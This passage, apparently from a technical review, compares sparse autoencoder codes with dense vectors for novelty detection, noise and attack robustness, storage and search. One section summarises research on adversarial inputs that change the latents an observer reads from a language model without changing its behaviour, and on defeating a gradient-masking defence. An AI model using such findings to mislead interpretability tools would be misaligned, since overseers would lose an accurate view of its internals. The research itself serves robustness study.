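Three 2026 studies of image classifiers trained on ImageNet make the most direct comparisons with dense vectors. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect out-of-distribution pictures, meaning pictures unlike the training data. The test sets range from close-ups of textures, which are easy to detect, to new categories that are hard to detect because they resemble familiar ones.

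*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examines which latents unfamiliar pictures activate. Some nature photographs that the classifier labelled "plantpot" strongly activated the latents typical of real plant pots but hardly any of those typical of rosehips. Across all classes, unfamiliar pictures activated the typical latents of their predicted class, but more weakly than familiar pictures did, and with less of the activity concentrated in the strongest latents. If SOM cells behave similarly, an unfamiliar picture will mostly activate the region of the class it resembles. A binary code would lose the difference in strength between familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

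Oh and colleagues turn each picture's activity on the main latents of its predicted class into shares that add up to 1, then compare these shares P with the class's average shares Q:

Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

If Q is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a picture with (0.55, 0.35, 0.1) scores 0.006 and one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) scores 0.35. Because the shares add up to 1, the score measures only how the activity is distributed, not how weak it is overall.

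In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on several layers of the classifier. They score a picture by the cosine similarity between its latents and the average latents of its predicted class, averaged over the layers.

The next table compares both methods with dense ones on the classifier ViT-B/16, with results averaged over the same five test sets. AUROC is the chance that an unfamiliar picture gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one, so random guessing gives 50%. The last column is the share of unfamiliar pictures that a method misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from its class average, relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. MDS++ scales all vectors to the same length before computing this distance.

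| Method | Vectors | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Dense | 84.1% | 47.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | Dense | 87.6% | 43.4% |
| MDS++ | Dense | 87.9% | 41.2% |
| Oh and colleagues | Sparse | 87.3% | 41.0% |
| Karmacharya and colleagues | Sparse, several layers | 88.9% | 38.8% |

Both SAE methods clearly beat nearest-neighbour distance, but Oh and colleagues' method only about equals MDS++, which they did not include in their comparison. On another classifier, Swin-T, their method had an AUROC of 86.0%, lower than the 88.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

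Karmacharya and colleagues have the best result in the table, but part of their advantage comes from using several layers. Nearest-neighbour distance improved even more than their method did when they gave it the extra layers. On the two hardest test sets, their method did no better than the relative Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, it averaged 84.0% AUROC over the five test sets, below the 87.0% for MDS++.

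Their best results also needed fairly dense codes. Detection improved as they allowed more active latents, up to about 448 of 2,048 (22%), which is far too many for a person to read.

The MDS++ figures come from *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026), which uses SAEs to improve existing detectors. Shin and Kim found that two pictures of the same class shared few active latents. Their average Jaccard similarity was about 0.09, which is about five shared latents when each picture has 32 active. A memory that required new pictures to overlap strongly with stored ones would therefore flag many ordinary pictures as novel.

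To get around this, Shin and Kim choose a fixed set of the 16 latents with the highest average activity for each class. They measure the Mahalanobis distance in the space of their 16 dictionary directions and add it, at half weight, to another detector's score. This improved detection of the hard, similar-looking pictures for all 18 detectors on all seven classifiers they tried. The next table shows the AUROC on those pictures when they added different sets of 16 directions to MDS++.

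| Directions added | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 74.7% | 78.9% |
| Random directions | 79.6% | 74.5% | 78.5% |
| Most active SAE latents | 81.2% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Principal component analysis for each class | 81.6% | 76.7% | 81.4% |

The choice of directions clearly matters, but principal component analysis, which needs no SAE, does slightly better on two of the three classifiers. The SAE is more consistent across all seven, but the method uses it only to choose directions and computes the final score from the dense vector.

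SAEs may be more useful for explaining a warning than for producing it. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the latents, then asked it whether the labels of each picture's most active latents fitted the picture. The labels fitted familiar pictures more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. Someone who receives a warning could therefore see which concepts the classifier had wrongly detected. But the same model wrote and judged the labels, and the researchers did not test whether people found them helpful.

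## Robustness to noise and to attack

Pedersen claims that a sparse distributed representation (SDR) keeps most of its meaning when bits flip or disappear. The claim covers only damage to a code that a program has already computed. If the input itself is noisy or altered, such as a grainy photograph or a text changed to mislead the program, the program may choose different active bits from the start. Ahmad and Hawkins analyze damage to the code mathematically, but most of the failures that researchers have found since involve changes to the input.

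### Damage to the stored code

At an overlap threshold of θ, a vector with w active bits still matches its original after losing w − θ of them. A lower threshold tolerates more damage but also lets more unrelated vectors match by accident.

To find the chance of such a false match, take one SDR, x, and count the vectors that share exactly b active bits with it:

C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first factor counts the ways to choose the shared bits from the active bits of x, and the second counts the ways to place the remaining w − b bits among its zeros. Adding up the cases from b = θ to b = w and dividing by the number of all possible vectors gives

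P(false match) = Σ C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w)

The chance of a false match is high for vectors as short as those in the first section, with n = 20 and w = 4. At a threshold of 3, of the 4,845 possible vectors, 4 × 16 = 64 share three bits with x and one shares all four. Longer vectors with more active bits have a much lower chance of a false match, even when the threshold allows half of the bits to be wrong.

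| n | w | Threshold | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 in 75 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 14,587 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 10 | under 1 in 10¹³ |
| 2,048 | 40 | 20 | about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵ |

Comparing a new vector with many stored ones multiplies the chance by at most their number. With n = 1,024, w = 21 and a threshold of 14, Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance of any false match among a billion stored vectors below 1 in 10¹². A program can even discard half of a vector's 40 active bits and match at a threshold of 10 with about the same safety, if n = 2,048. (Storing many patterns in one union is much riskier, as the figures for novelty detection showed.)

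Flipped bits do more harm than lost ones because a sparse vector has many zeros that can flip to ones. If noise flips 1% of the bits in a vector with n = 2,048 and w = 40, it removes 0.4 active bits on average and adds about 20 false ones.

| Damage | Active bits afterwards | Overlap with the original | Jaccard similarity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the active bits lost | 30 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
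| 1% of all bits flipped | about 60 | 39.6 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 5% of all bits flipped | about 138 | 38 | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Plain overlap hardly changes under noise because it ignores false bits. A vector with every bit on would therefore count as a perfect match. Jaccard and cosine similarity both penalize false bits, so whether the code is robust to 5% noise depends on the measure.

The code's length and redundancy protect it from flips, not its sparsity. A dense binary vector of the same length, with 1,024 bits on, keeps a Jaccard similarity of 0.98 with its original after 1% of its bits flip, while two unrelated such vectors score about 0.33. ASCII is fragile because it is short and has no redundancy. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, report that extra length does not reduce false matches with dense vectors, but they tested a pattern of 24 active bits at a threshold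 of 12. A random vector with half its bits on shares 12 of those 24 on average, so it matches more than half the time at any length.

The calculation also changes if the computer stores only the positions of the active bits. Each position takes 11 bits, since there are 2,048 possibilities. Flipping 1% of the stored bits damages about one position in ten, which leaves about 36 of the 40 correct and gives a Jaccard similarity of about 0.81.

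### Patterns that are not random

The formula assumes that every pattern is equally likely. A useful embedding violates this assumption by design, since similar items must have similar codes. Ahmad and Scheinkman acknowledge that error rates rise as patterns become less uniform, and that one can't expect an error rate much below 10% from a system that mostly receives ten inputs.

Real overlaps are far higher than the formula predicts. On Rasa's map, "saxophone" and "lead" share 56.1% of their active cells, whereas random patterns would share about 2%. A threshold of half the active cells, which looks extremely safe in the table, would treat the two words as a match.

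Maps make this problem worse if each item activates a single compact patch. Suppose every patch is round and covers 40 of 2,048 cells. Two patches then share at least half their cells whenever their centres are within about three cells of each other, which is true of about 1 pair in 80. For random patterns of the same size, the chance is 1 in 4 × 10²⁵. Shuffling the positions of the cells would not help, because the same cells would still be active together.

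Many of these matches are correct, since neighbouring patches should have similar meanings, but they limit how much damage a code can take before a program confuses related items. If "cat" and "dog" share 25 of their 40 bits, the threshold has to be at least 26 to separate them, so a code can lose at most 14 bits and still match, instead of 20.

De Sousa Webber claims that a bit that slips to a nearby cell does negligible harm on a map, but plain overlap counts only exact matches and ignores how close the slipped bit lands. The claim holds better when many bits slip together. If the 40 active cells form a 5 × 8 block and the whole block moves by one cell, 32 or 35 of them still coincide with the original. If no two active cells were adjacent, none would coincide after the move. De Sousa Webber expects such slips because biological tissue is imprecise, but digital memory has no special tendency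 to produce them. When a position is stored as a row number and a column number, flipping a single bit moves the cell by one step only if it is the last bit of either number.

### Noise in the input

Ahmad and Scheinkman of Numenta tested whether sparse networks cope better with noisy inputs. They trained small convolutional networks, which slide filters across an image, to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits. After each layer of the sparse networks, a step called k-winners kept the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. The step favoured units that had not been active recently, to prevent a few units from winning every time. In the last hidden layer, 70% of the connection weights were fixed at zero.

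The researchers then turned between 0% and 50% of each test picture's pixels nearly white, in steps of 5 percentage points. The noise score is the total number of correct answers across all 11 noise levels, out of a possible 110,000. The table gives averages over ten training runs for the networks with two convolutional layers.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Noise score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 99.31% | 97,040 |
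| Sparse | 99.09% | 103,764 |
| Sparse, but with all connection weights | 98.20% | 100,322 |
| Dense convolutions, sparse hidden layer | 99.13% | 100,318 |
| Sparse convolutions, dense hidden layer | 98.89% | 102,328 |
| Sparse convolutions, hidden layer with sparse weights but dense activations | 98.92% | 70,566 |

The sparse network classified 94% of the noisy and clean pictures correctly, and the dense one 88%. But the network in the last row, which had sparse weights without sparse activations, scored much lower than the fully dense network. This contradicts Ahmad and Scheinkman's conclusion that sparsity helps at any level. The benefit seems to come mainly from keeping few units active.

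The sparse network also had 64 filters in its second layer, compared with 30 in the dense one, which may explain part of its lead. The network in the fourth row allows a cleaner comparison because its convolutional layers match those of the dense network. Its gain over the dense network is about 3,300, half of that lead.

A second experiment used one-second recordings of spoken digits from the Google Speech Commands collection, mixed with white noise. Here the two networks had the same number of filters and units. The sparse network scored 11,233 and the dense one 8,730, though their accuracy on clean recordings was nearly equal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and often makes networks more robust, lowered the dense network's score to 7,681.

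This is reasonable evidence that sparse activations make small networks more robust to random noise. It doesn't show that the same units stayed active under noise, because the researchers measured only the final answers. The networks also had no ordered layout. Later work on larger image models has often studied other kinds of sparsity. For example, *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) compares networks with sparse and dense weights on corrupted images, but sparse weights alone did badly in the digit experiment.

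### How a small change alters the active set

Choosing the K highest scores creates a sharp cut-off, and an item's scores can lie very close to it. Suppose K = 2 and a photograph scores 0.90 for "dog", 0.52 for "outdoors" and 0.50 for "snow". A slight change in brightness that raises "snow" to 0.53 replaces "outdoors" with "snow" in the code. In a binary code, this changes half of the active bits. With a ReLU instead of the cut-off, the only change would be a rise of 0.03 in one coordinate.

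Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, gives this closeness an exact definition. The margin of a latent in a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the distance its score can move, with all other scores fixed, before it enters or leaves the active set:

- For an active latent, the margin is its score minus the highest inactive score.
- For an inactive latent, it is its score minus the lowest active score.

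If the score being subtracted is negative, zero replaces it. In the example, "outdoors" has a margin of 0.02 and "snow" one of −0.02.

Li switched off one latent at a time in small language models and recorded the changes in the next layer's SAE. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, the set of active latents changed in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the latents that entered or left the set accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the coordinates, on average. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, latents that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

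Pedersen's map has the same kind of cut-off, since it activates the K closest cells. On a well-ordered map, though, the cells just outside the cut-off usually lie along the edge of the active patch, so a small change in the input should move the edge by about a cell and preserve most of the overlap. Pedersen didn't measure this, and a torn map would behave less well.

For language models, paraphrasing is a practical test of the cut-off. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a latent active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Common latents usually did, but rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, often did not. How often the rare latents stayed active depended on K and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary.

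| | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare latents still active after a paraphrase | 64.5% | 59.1% | 49.7% |
| Inputs with a gap below 0.01 at the cut-off | 10% | 27% | 54% |

Raising K, the number of latents kept active, lowers the cut-off to where many latents have nearly equal scores. In one model, the latents closest to the cut-off dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Keeping fewer latents active therefore makes the code easier to read and more stable, but makes reconstruction less accurate.

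Huang and colleagues tried to widen the gap at the cut-off directly, but this quadrupled the reconstruction error. They had more success with a training penalty that applies when an active latent falls behind its closest competing latents on a paraphrase. On new texts, the penalty raised the survival of rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The gain was small in a Qwen model and absent in a Gemma model. Some dropouts are correct, because a latent for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

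*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that interference between latents can contribute to the losses in addition to the cut-off, because several active directions may together cancel part of another. With the three directions in a plane, for example, adding a second feature halved the reading of the first. But interference did not fully explain the losses on real prompts.

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) examined 27 SAEs from eight language models on 1,000 prompts, looking for latents that changed in the same direction across several variants of a prompt. In all 27 SAEs, irrelevant context and new formatting caused larger changes of this kind than edits to punctuation or single words.

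These changes are partly predictable. On new variants, the latents that Mei and Ma had picked moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly selected latents. The changes also affect programs that rely on the latents. Taking the changes into account improved predictions of which prompts a safety classifier would repeatedly get wrong, raising AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 for one model and from 0.901 to 0.958 for another.

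### A defence that failed

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Attackers usually find such alterations using the network's gradient, which indicates how each small change to the input would affect the output. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed making the gradient useless to attackers by replacing ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations in each layer.

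Xiao and colleagues used nearly the same step as Ahmad and Scheinkman did in the same year, but for almost the opposite reason. Numenta's argument relies on sparse codes changing little under noise. Xiao and colleagues wanted the active set to change constantly, so that the output would change too erratically for an attacker to follow. They proved that in a wider layer, a smaller change in the input can alter the set. The two views are compatible up to a point, because swapping one of 40 active units leaves the other 39 in place, but one swap can trigger more in later layers.

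The defence seemed to work at first. On CIFAR-10 pictures altered by the strongest attack tested, an ordinary ReLU network was 0% accurate and the new network 13.1%. With adversarial training, which includes altered pictures in the training data, the new network reached about 50% and the ReLU network 43.6%.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested the published networks with attacks designed for this defence. Accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it. The jumps had only hidden the harmful alterations from the standard tests. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise attributes the apparent protection to gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training would have worked better without the rule.

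Other uses of sparsity may still help against attacks. *MeanSparse* (2024) starts with large image models that are already robust and suppresses small deviations of their features from the average, instead of keeping a fixed number of the strongest activations. It reports better robustness for several leading models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though too much suppression lowers accuracy on images that haven't been attacked.

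*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that inserting an SAE into a language model made attacks developed on the original model less effective, and that sparser SAEs weakened them more. But Tramèr and colleagues consider such transferred attacks a weak test in many cases. Given the experience with k-winners-take-all, convincing evidence of robustness would require tests against attacks designed for the modified model.

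### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker may also want to change what an observer reads from a model without changing the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is often possible. Changing a single token could replace most of a text's active latents or make them resemble those of an unrelated text. Simple classifiers on the model's dense activations still recognised the text's general subject, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

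This comparison favours the dense activations, because each classifier had to detect only one broad property, such as whether a review was positive, while the SAE had to preserve its whole set of active latents. A classifier trained on the latents might have survived as well.

The same researchers also tried replacing one word with a harmless synonym. This reduced the overlap between the sets of active latents by about 30%, but never switched on or off any of the latents they were tracking, which were the strongest and weakest for each text. The changes must have affected other latents, as one would expect if most changes happen near the cut-off. Someone who reads only the few strongest latents may therefore get a more stable description than the 30% drop suggests.

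*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines the 20 strongest latents in five language models. The table gives their lowest Jaccard similarities under rewording, averaged over the layers. A similarity of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 latents were the same, and 0.13 means about five.

| Language model | One synonym | Synonyms for all content words before the target word | Sentence rephrased |
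|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The search may have missed rewordings that do more damage. Ladner and Althoff calculated how many latents are guaranteed to survive any change within a region around the original vectors. For an SAE on GPT-2, they could guarantee only two or three of the 20, even after training the SAE to resist such changes. More probably survive when real sentences are reworded, because the region also contains vectors that no sentence produces.

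A change in the SAE's latents isn't always an error. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful description of a model should change when the model's behavior does. Dictionary synonyms can also alter the meaning of a sentence, so some of the new latents may be correct.

Other SAE designs could reduce the part caused by the SAE. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under a modified training objective, there is a limit on how far the best sparse code can move when the input moves by a given amount. This prevents large jumps, though a latent near zero could still switch on or off. Replacing TopK may also reduce another kind of instability, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that ReLU SAEs agreed much better between training runs, though they were somewhat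 less accurate.

A more robust network might also be easier to describe. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared image networks with different amounts of adversarial training. At equal sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks better. This would fit with those networks having less superposition, although nobody can measure superposition in them directly. In the toy models of *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training led networks to drop more features over a range of sparsity levels. If large networks do the same, part of the gain in readability would come from representing fewer features.

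## Storage and search

Pedersen also claims that sparse distributed representations (SDRs) take little space and are quick to compare. A code with 2% of its bits on takes more than 2% of the space needed to store every bit, because the computer has to record where the "on" bits are. In a 2,048-bit code, each position takes 11 bits to record, so 40 positions take 440 bits, or 55 bytes. Storing all 2,048 bits would take 256 bytes.

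Whether 55 bytes is small depends on the alternative.

| Code | What the computer keeps | Bytes per item |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 768 dimensions | 32 bits per number | 3,072 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions | 8 bits per number | 768 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions | 1 bit per number | 96 |
| SDR, 40 of 2,048 active | 11-bit positions | 55 |
| Semantic fingerprint, 328 of 16,384 active | 14-bit positions | 574 |
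| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) code, 32 of 16,384 active | 14-bit positions, 16-bit values | 120 |

The SDR is 56 times smaller than the 32-bit dense vector but more than half the size of the one-bit version. The SAE code is slightly larger than the one-bit version, and the fingerprint is six times larger.

Dense vectors with 32-bit numbers are too easy a baseline. In *PUMA*, Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) cut the numbers in several dense embeddings to 8 bits, and nDCG changed by at most 0.001. nDCG measures search quality from 0 to 1 and is high when the right results come near the top of the list. With one bit per number, *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) reports significantly worse results in every category of task. Training a network to produce binary codes helps, and *Matryoshka Hash Representations for Model-Aware Compact Semantic Retrieval* (2026)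 reaches an nDCG of 0.556 with 32 bytes and 0.502 with 16, less space than any code in the table.

An SDR could be compressed further. If all of the 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ possible SDRs of this size are equally likely, a code needs at least 280 bits (35 bytes) on average. On an ordered map, some SDRs are more likely than others. A program can record a solid block of 5 × 8 cells as five runs of eight, each with a starting position and a length, which takes about 70 bits. This saving comes from the layout rather than from sparsity, because shuffling the cells would remove it. But the block takes few bits to store because it carries little information. If every item activated a block of the same shape, there would be at most 2,048 codes, and an 11-bit number could replace each one.

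### Searching with an inverted index

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. For each dimension, it lists the items in which that dimension is active, with their values. If a query has 0.9 for "dog" and 0.4 for "snow", the program reads only those two lists and skips every item that is on neither. It multiplies each listed value by the query's value for that dimension and adds the result to the item's score.

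The cost depends on how evenly the items use the dimensions. Paria, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing FLOPs to Learn Efficient Sparse Representations*, write pⱼ for the share of items in which dimension j is active. If queries resemble the stored items, the expected number of multiplications per stored item is

Σ pⱼ²

For example, an embedding might have 1,000 dimensions, with an average of 10 active per item. If all dimensions are equally common, each pⱼ is 0.01 and the sum of pⱼ² is 0.1. If five dimensions are active in every item and the other 995 are equally common, with an average of five active per item, the sum is about 5. Search then needs about 50 times as many multiplications, though the codes take the same space.

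The usual sparsity penalty doesn't distinguish between even and uneven use of the dimensions, so Paria and colleagues train with the FLOPs regulariser instead (FLOPs are floating-point operations). It sums aⱼ² over all dimensions, where aⱼ is the average absolute value on dimension j. Two dimensions that both average 0.5 add 0.5 to the penalty, while averages of 1 and 0 add 1. The usual penalty would be the same for both pairs. However, an even spread suits the index better than the reader. "Outdoors" applies to far more photographs than "merganser", and this penalty favours splitting up the common concept or dropping it.

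Fewer multiplications don't always make a search faster. Paria and colleagues point out that ordinary processors and graphics processors are built for dense multiplication, which reads memory in order and handles many numbers at once. According to *Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a search with two active dimensions out of 8,192 needs about 4,000 times fewer multiplications than a search with two-dimensional dense vectors, because two sparse vectors rarely share an active dimension. The search times in *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured on graphics processors with a million stored items, show a much smaller gain.

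| Active dimensions | Dense vector of that length | Sparse vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.40 ms | 0.23 ms |
| 16 | 1.75 ms | 0.80 ms |
| 64 | 3.97 ms | 3.22 ms |
| 4,096 | 68.5 ms | 45.7 ms |

Guo and colleagues claim that search is 300 times faster with two active dimensions than with a full dense vector of 4,096. Cutting the dense vector to two dimensions also makes search 49 times faster, so the sparse code's real advantage must be that it remains more accurate at that size.

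Attimonelli and colleagues report that sparse codes made an exact search of 542,246 pictures about 25 times faster, taking 17 seconds for some 20,000 queries instead of the 424 needed with dense vectors. On a pool of 5,000 pictures, the dense search was faster. On the larger pool, the dense search ran at only about 0.2 trillion operations a second, far below what a current graphics processor can do, so a better dense program would probably narrow the gap.

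### Sparse codes against shortened dense vectors

The main dense alternative is Matryoshka representation learning, after which Matryoshka SAEs are named. It trains the first 8, 16 or 32 dimensions of an embedding to also work on their own, so users can shorten the embedding to the length they need.

Wen and colleagues' alternative, contrastive sparse representation, trains a TopK SAE on finished embeddings and adds a contrastive loss that keeps the codes of different items apart. They tested it on ImageNet by finding the most similar training picture and checking its category. With eight active dimensions, the category was correct 67.8% of the time for the sparse code and 62.2% for the Matryoshka embedding. With 32, the scores were 70.2% and 69.5%, close to the full vector's 71.2%.

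Guo and colleagues extended the method to codes with as few as two active latents. They start training with 64 active latents and gradually lower the number, use labelled pairs of similar items, and adjust the embedding model itself. These changes cut the share of dead latents from over 80% to about 20%. On six kinds of text task, the average score with two active latents rose from 44 to 58, compared with 70 for the full embedding.

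Both studies compare codes with the same number of active dimensions. This favours the sparse codes because they must also store the positions of their active dimensions. The next table instead compares codes of similar size, assuming 16 bits per value.

| Data | Sparse code | Score | Matryoshka embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8 active, 29 bytes | 67.8 | 16 dimensions, 32 bytes | 67.9 |
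| ImageNet | 16 active, 58 bytes | 69.2 | 32 dimensions, 64 bytes | 69.5 |
| ImageNet | 32 active, 116 bytes | 70.2 | 64 dimensions, 128 bytes | 70.2 |
| Text tasks | 2 active, 7.5 bytes | 58.3 | 4 dimensions, 8 bytes | 40.8 |
| Text tasks | 16 active, 60 bytes | 65.2 | 32 dimensions, 64 bytes | 56.4 |
| Text tasks | 64 active, 240 bytes | 68.1 | 128 dimensions, 256 bytes | 65.7 |

The advantage disappears on ImageNet. The sparse method is still easier to adopt because it takes about half an hour to train on top of an existing model, while the Matryoshka method retrains the whole network. On text, the newer sparse codes are clearly better at every size, especially the smallest ones.

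Very short codes keep broad distinctions but lose fine ones. On a set of questions to a bank, codes with two active dimensions identified the right request type out of 77 only 17% of the time. When Guo and colleagues merged the 77 types into eight broad groups, accuracy rose to 88%.

Guo and colleagues also tried a binary version with 64 active latents out of 16,384. The values are never negative, so the binary code is 64 ones and the rest zeros, which makes it an SDR. Dropping the values lowered the classification score from 80.0 to 74.1 and the retrieval score from 47.9 to 40.3. They count this as a 64-bit code and report that it beats a 64-bit dense vector. But all of its information is in the positions of the ones, and storing 64 positions at 14 bits each takes 896 bits. A fair comparison would use a dense vector with about 14 times as many bits as theirs.

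Attimonelli and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a dense autoencoder on the same data as their sparse codes, with vectors of the same size in bytes. The sparse codes, which represent pictures and text with 128 to 160 active latents, gave better search results in 12 of 15 tests. This is good evidence that sparsity itself can help, although both codes used 32-bit values, and the result might differ after rounding.

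### Recommending new items

Online shops and streaming services store an embedding for every product, song or film, so size matters there too. Some methods compress existing embeddings with an SAE. Others learn sparse codes directly from records of what people clicked or bought, as in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (2026). *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2026) reports that SAE compression has beaten Matryoshka truncation and run in a live system with about 100 million items. It also reports that sparse codes learned directly have roughly matched the accuracy of dense embeddings in a fraction of the space.

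Their own study is about new items that nobody has bought or played yet. The system compares a new item's text, pictures or sound with the items a user already likes, and saves time by averaging those items into one vector. This works badly for people with several interests. Suppose a listener has played one classical piece and nine pop songs. A new classical piece has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and −0.05 to each of the others, for a total of 0.35. A podcast with a similarity of 0.05 to all ten gets 0.5 and ranks higher. Sparse vectors of unrelated items usually share no active dimension, so the small similarities become exactly zero and the classical piece ranks higher, with 0.8 against the podcast's 0.

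On four datasets, sparse codes improved the ranking of new items by 16.6% to 75.5% over dense methods with similar storage. Some of this improvement may come from an extra step that exaggerates the largest coordinates before the smaller ones are dropped. Meehan and Pauwels found that suppressing weak similarities between dense vectors closed most of the accuracy gap between 64-dimensional and 384-dimensional embeddings. This requires comparing each new item with every old one, which is too slow for a large catalogue.

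### Words as dimensions

SPLADE, a search model introduced in 2021, has one dimension for each entry in a language model's vocabulary. Models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words, so at every position in a text they can already score how well each vocabulary entry would fit. If Lᵢⱼ is the score of entry j at position i, SPLADE gives that entry the weight

wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(Lᵢⱼ))

In "the mechanic fixed my car", the model might give "automobile" a score of 2 at the position of "car" and a score below zero at every other position. "Automobile" then gets a weight of log 3, or 1.10, so a search for that word finds the sentence even though the word isn't in it. Training with the FLOPs regulariser keeps most of the other weights at zero.

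SPLADE fell behind as dense models improved. In *SPARSEUP*, Formal, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to newer language models, which produce so many scores above zero that training starts with an almost dense vector. They fix this by subtracting a constant from every score. They also merge entries such as "paris" and "Paris", and limit how many entries each position can activate. The table gives the average nDCG, out of 100, on 13 datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests.

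| Model | What it stores for a document | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SPLADE-v3 | Weights for vocabulary entries | 51.7 |
| DenseOn | One dense vector | 57.9 |
| LateOn | A dense vector for each token | 58.9 |
| SPARSEUP-v2 | Weights for vocabulary entries | 59.2 |

The last three models are of similar size and had similar training data, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Sparse retrieval has caught up among models with fewer than 150 million parameters, though the table doesn't cover embedding models with billions. With the new codes, an average passage has 180 active entries. At 16 bits each for position and value, these take 720 bytes, nearly as much as a 768-dimensional dense vector at 8 bits per number. The codes' advantage over LateOn is speed, since they need about a tenth of the computation.

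### SAE latents as index terms

Vocabulary entries don't match concepts exactly. "Fall" is one dimension for both autumn and a drop from a ladder, and words with the same meaning in different languages rarely share a dimension. *From Tokens to Concepts* (Zong, Vast et al., 2026) replaces SPLADE's vocabulary with 65,536 SAE latents and then trains the whole system for search. The paper reports that this matches SPLADE's accuracy closely and runs more efficiently. Training the SAE first for reconstruction and then for search worked better than training it for both at once. The search training may also change what a latent responds to, so labels written before it would need checking.

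*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) leaves the dense search model unchanged and uses SAE latents of its embeddings as index terms, giving rare latents more weight. The search covered 8.8 million passages. The accuracy score below is 1 if the right passage always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and so on down to tenth place. Computation is measured as the expected number of multiplications per passage.

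| Method | Accuracy | Index size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard formula based on word counts | 0.183 | 0.67 GB | 0.13 |
| SPLADE, an early version | 0.340 | 2.60 GB | 1.35 |
| Up to 24 latents per passage | 0.343 | 0.57 GB | 0.11 |
| Up to 65 latents per passage | 0.368 | 1.27 GB | 0.74 |
| The original dense embeddings | 0.411 | – | – |

The smaller latent index matches the accuracy of early SPLADE in less than a quarter of the space. Later versions of SPLADE are more accurate but need heavier training, so Park and colleagues left them out. Storing 8.8 million dense vectors of 768 dimensions takes 6.8 GB at 8 bits per number and 0.85 GB at one bit. The latents take much less space than dense vectors that keep their full accuracy, but they lose at least a tenth of the score.

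Latents help most when the query and the passage use different words. One query was about when the "womb" rises during pregnancy, while the right passage used the word "uterus". Both activated a latent labelled "Uterine anatomy and health significance". On the 988 queries where BM25's top 1,000 results did not include the right passage, the larger latent index scored 0.143, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for the dense model.

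### What a single dense vector cannot retrieve

Dense vectors have a limit that more training cannot remove. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that for any fixed number of dimensions, some collections contain sets of documents that no query can return as the top results.

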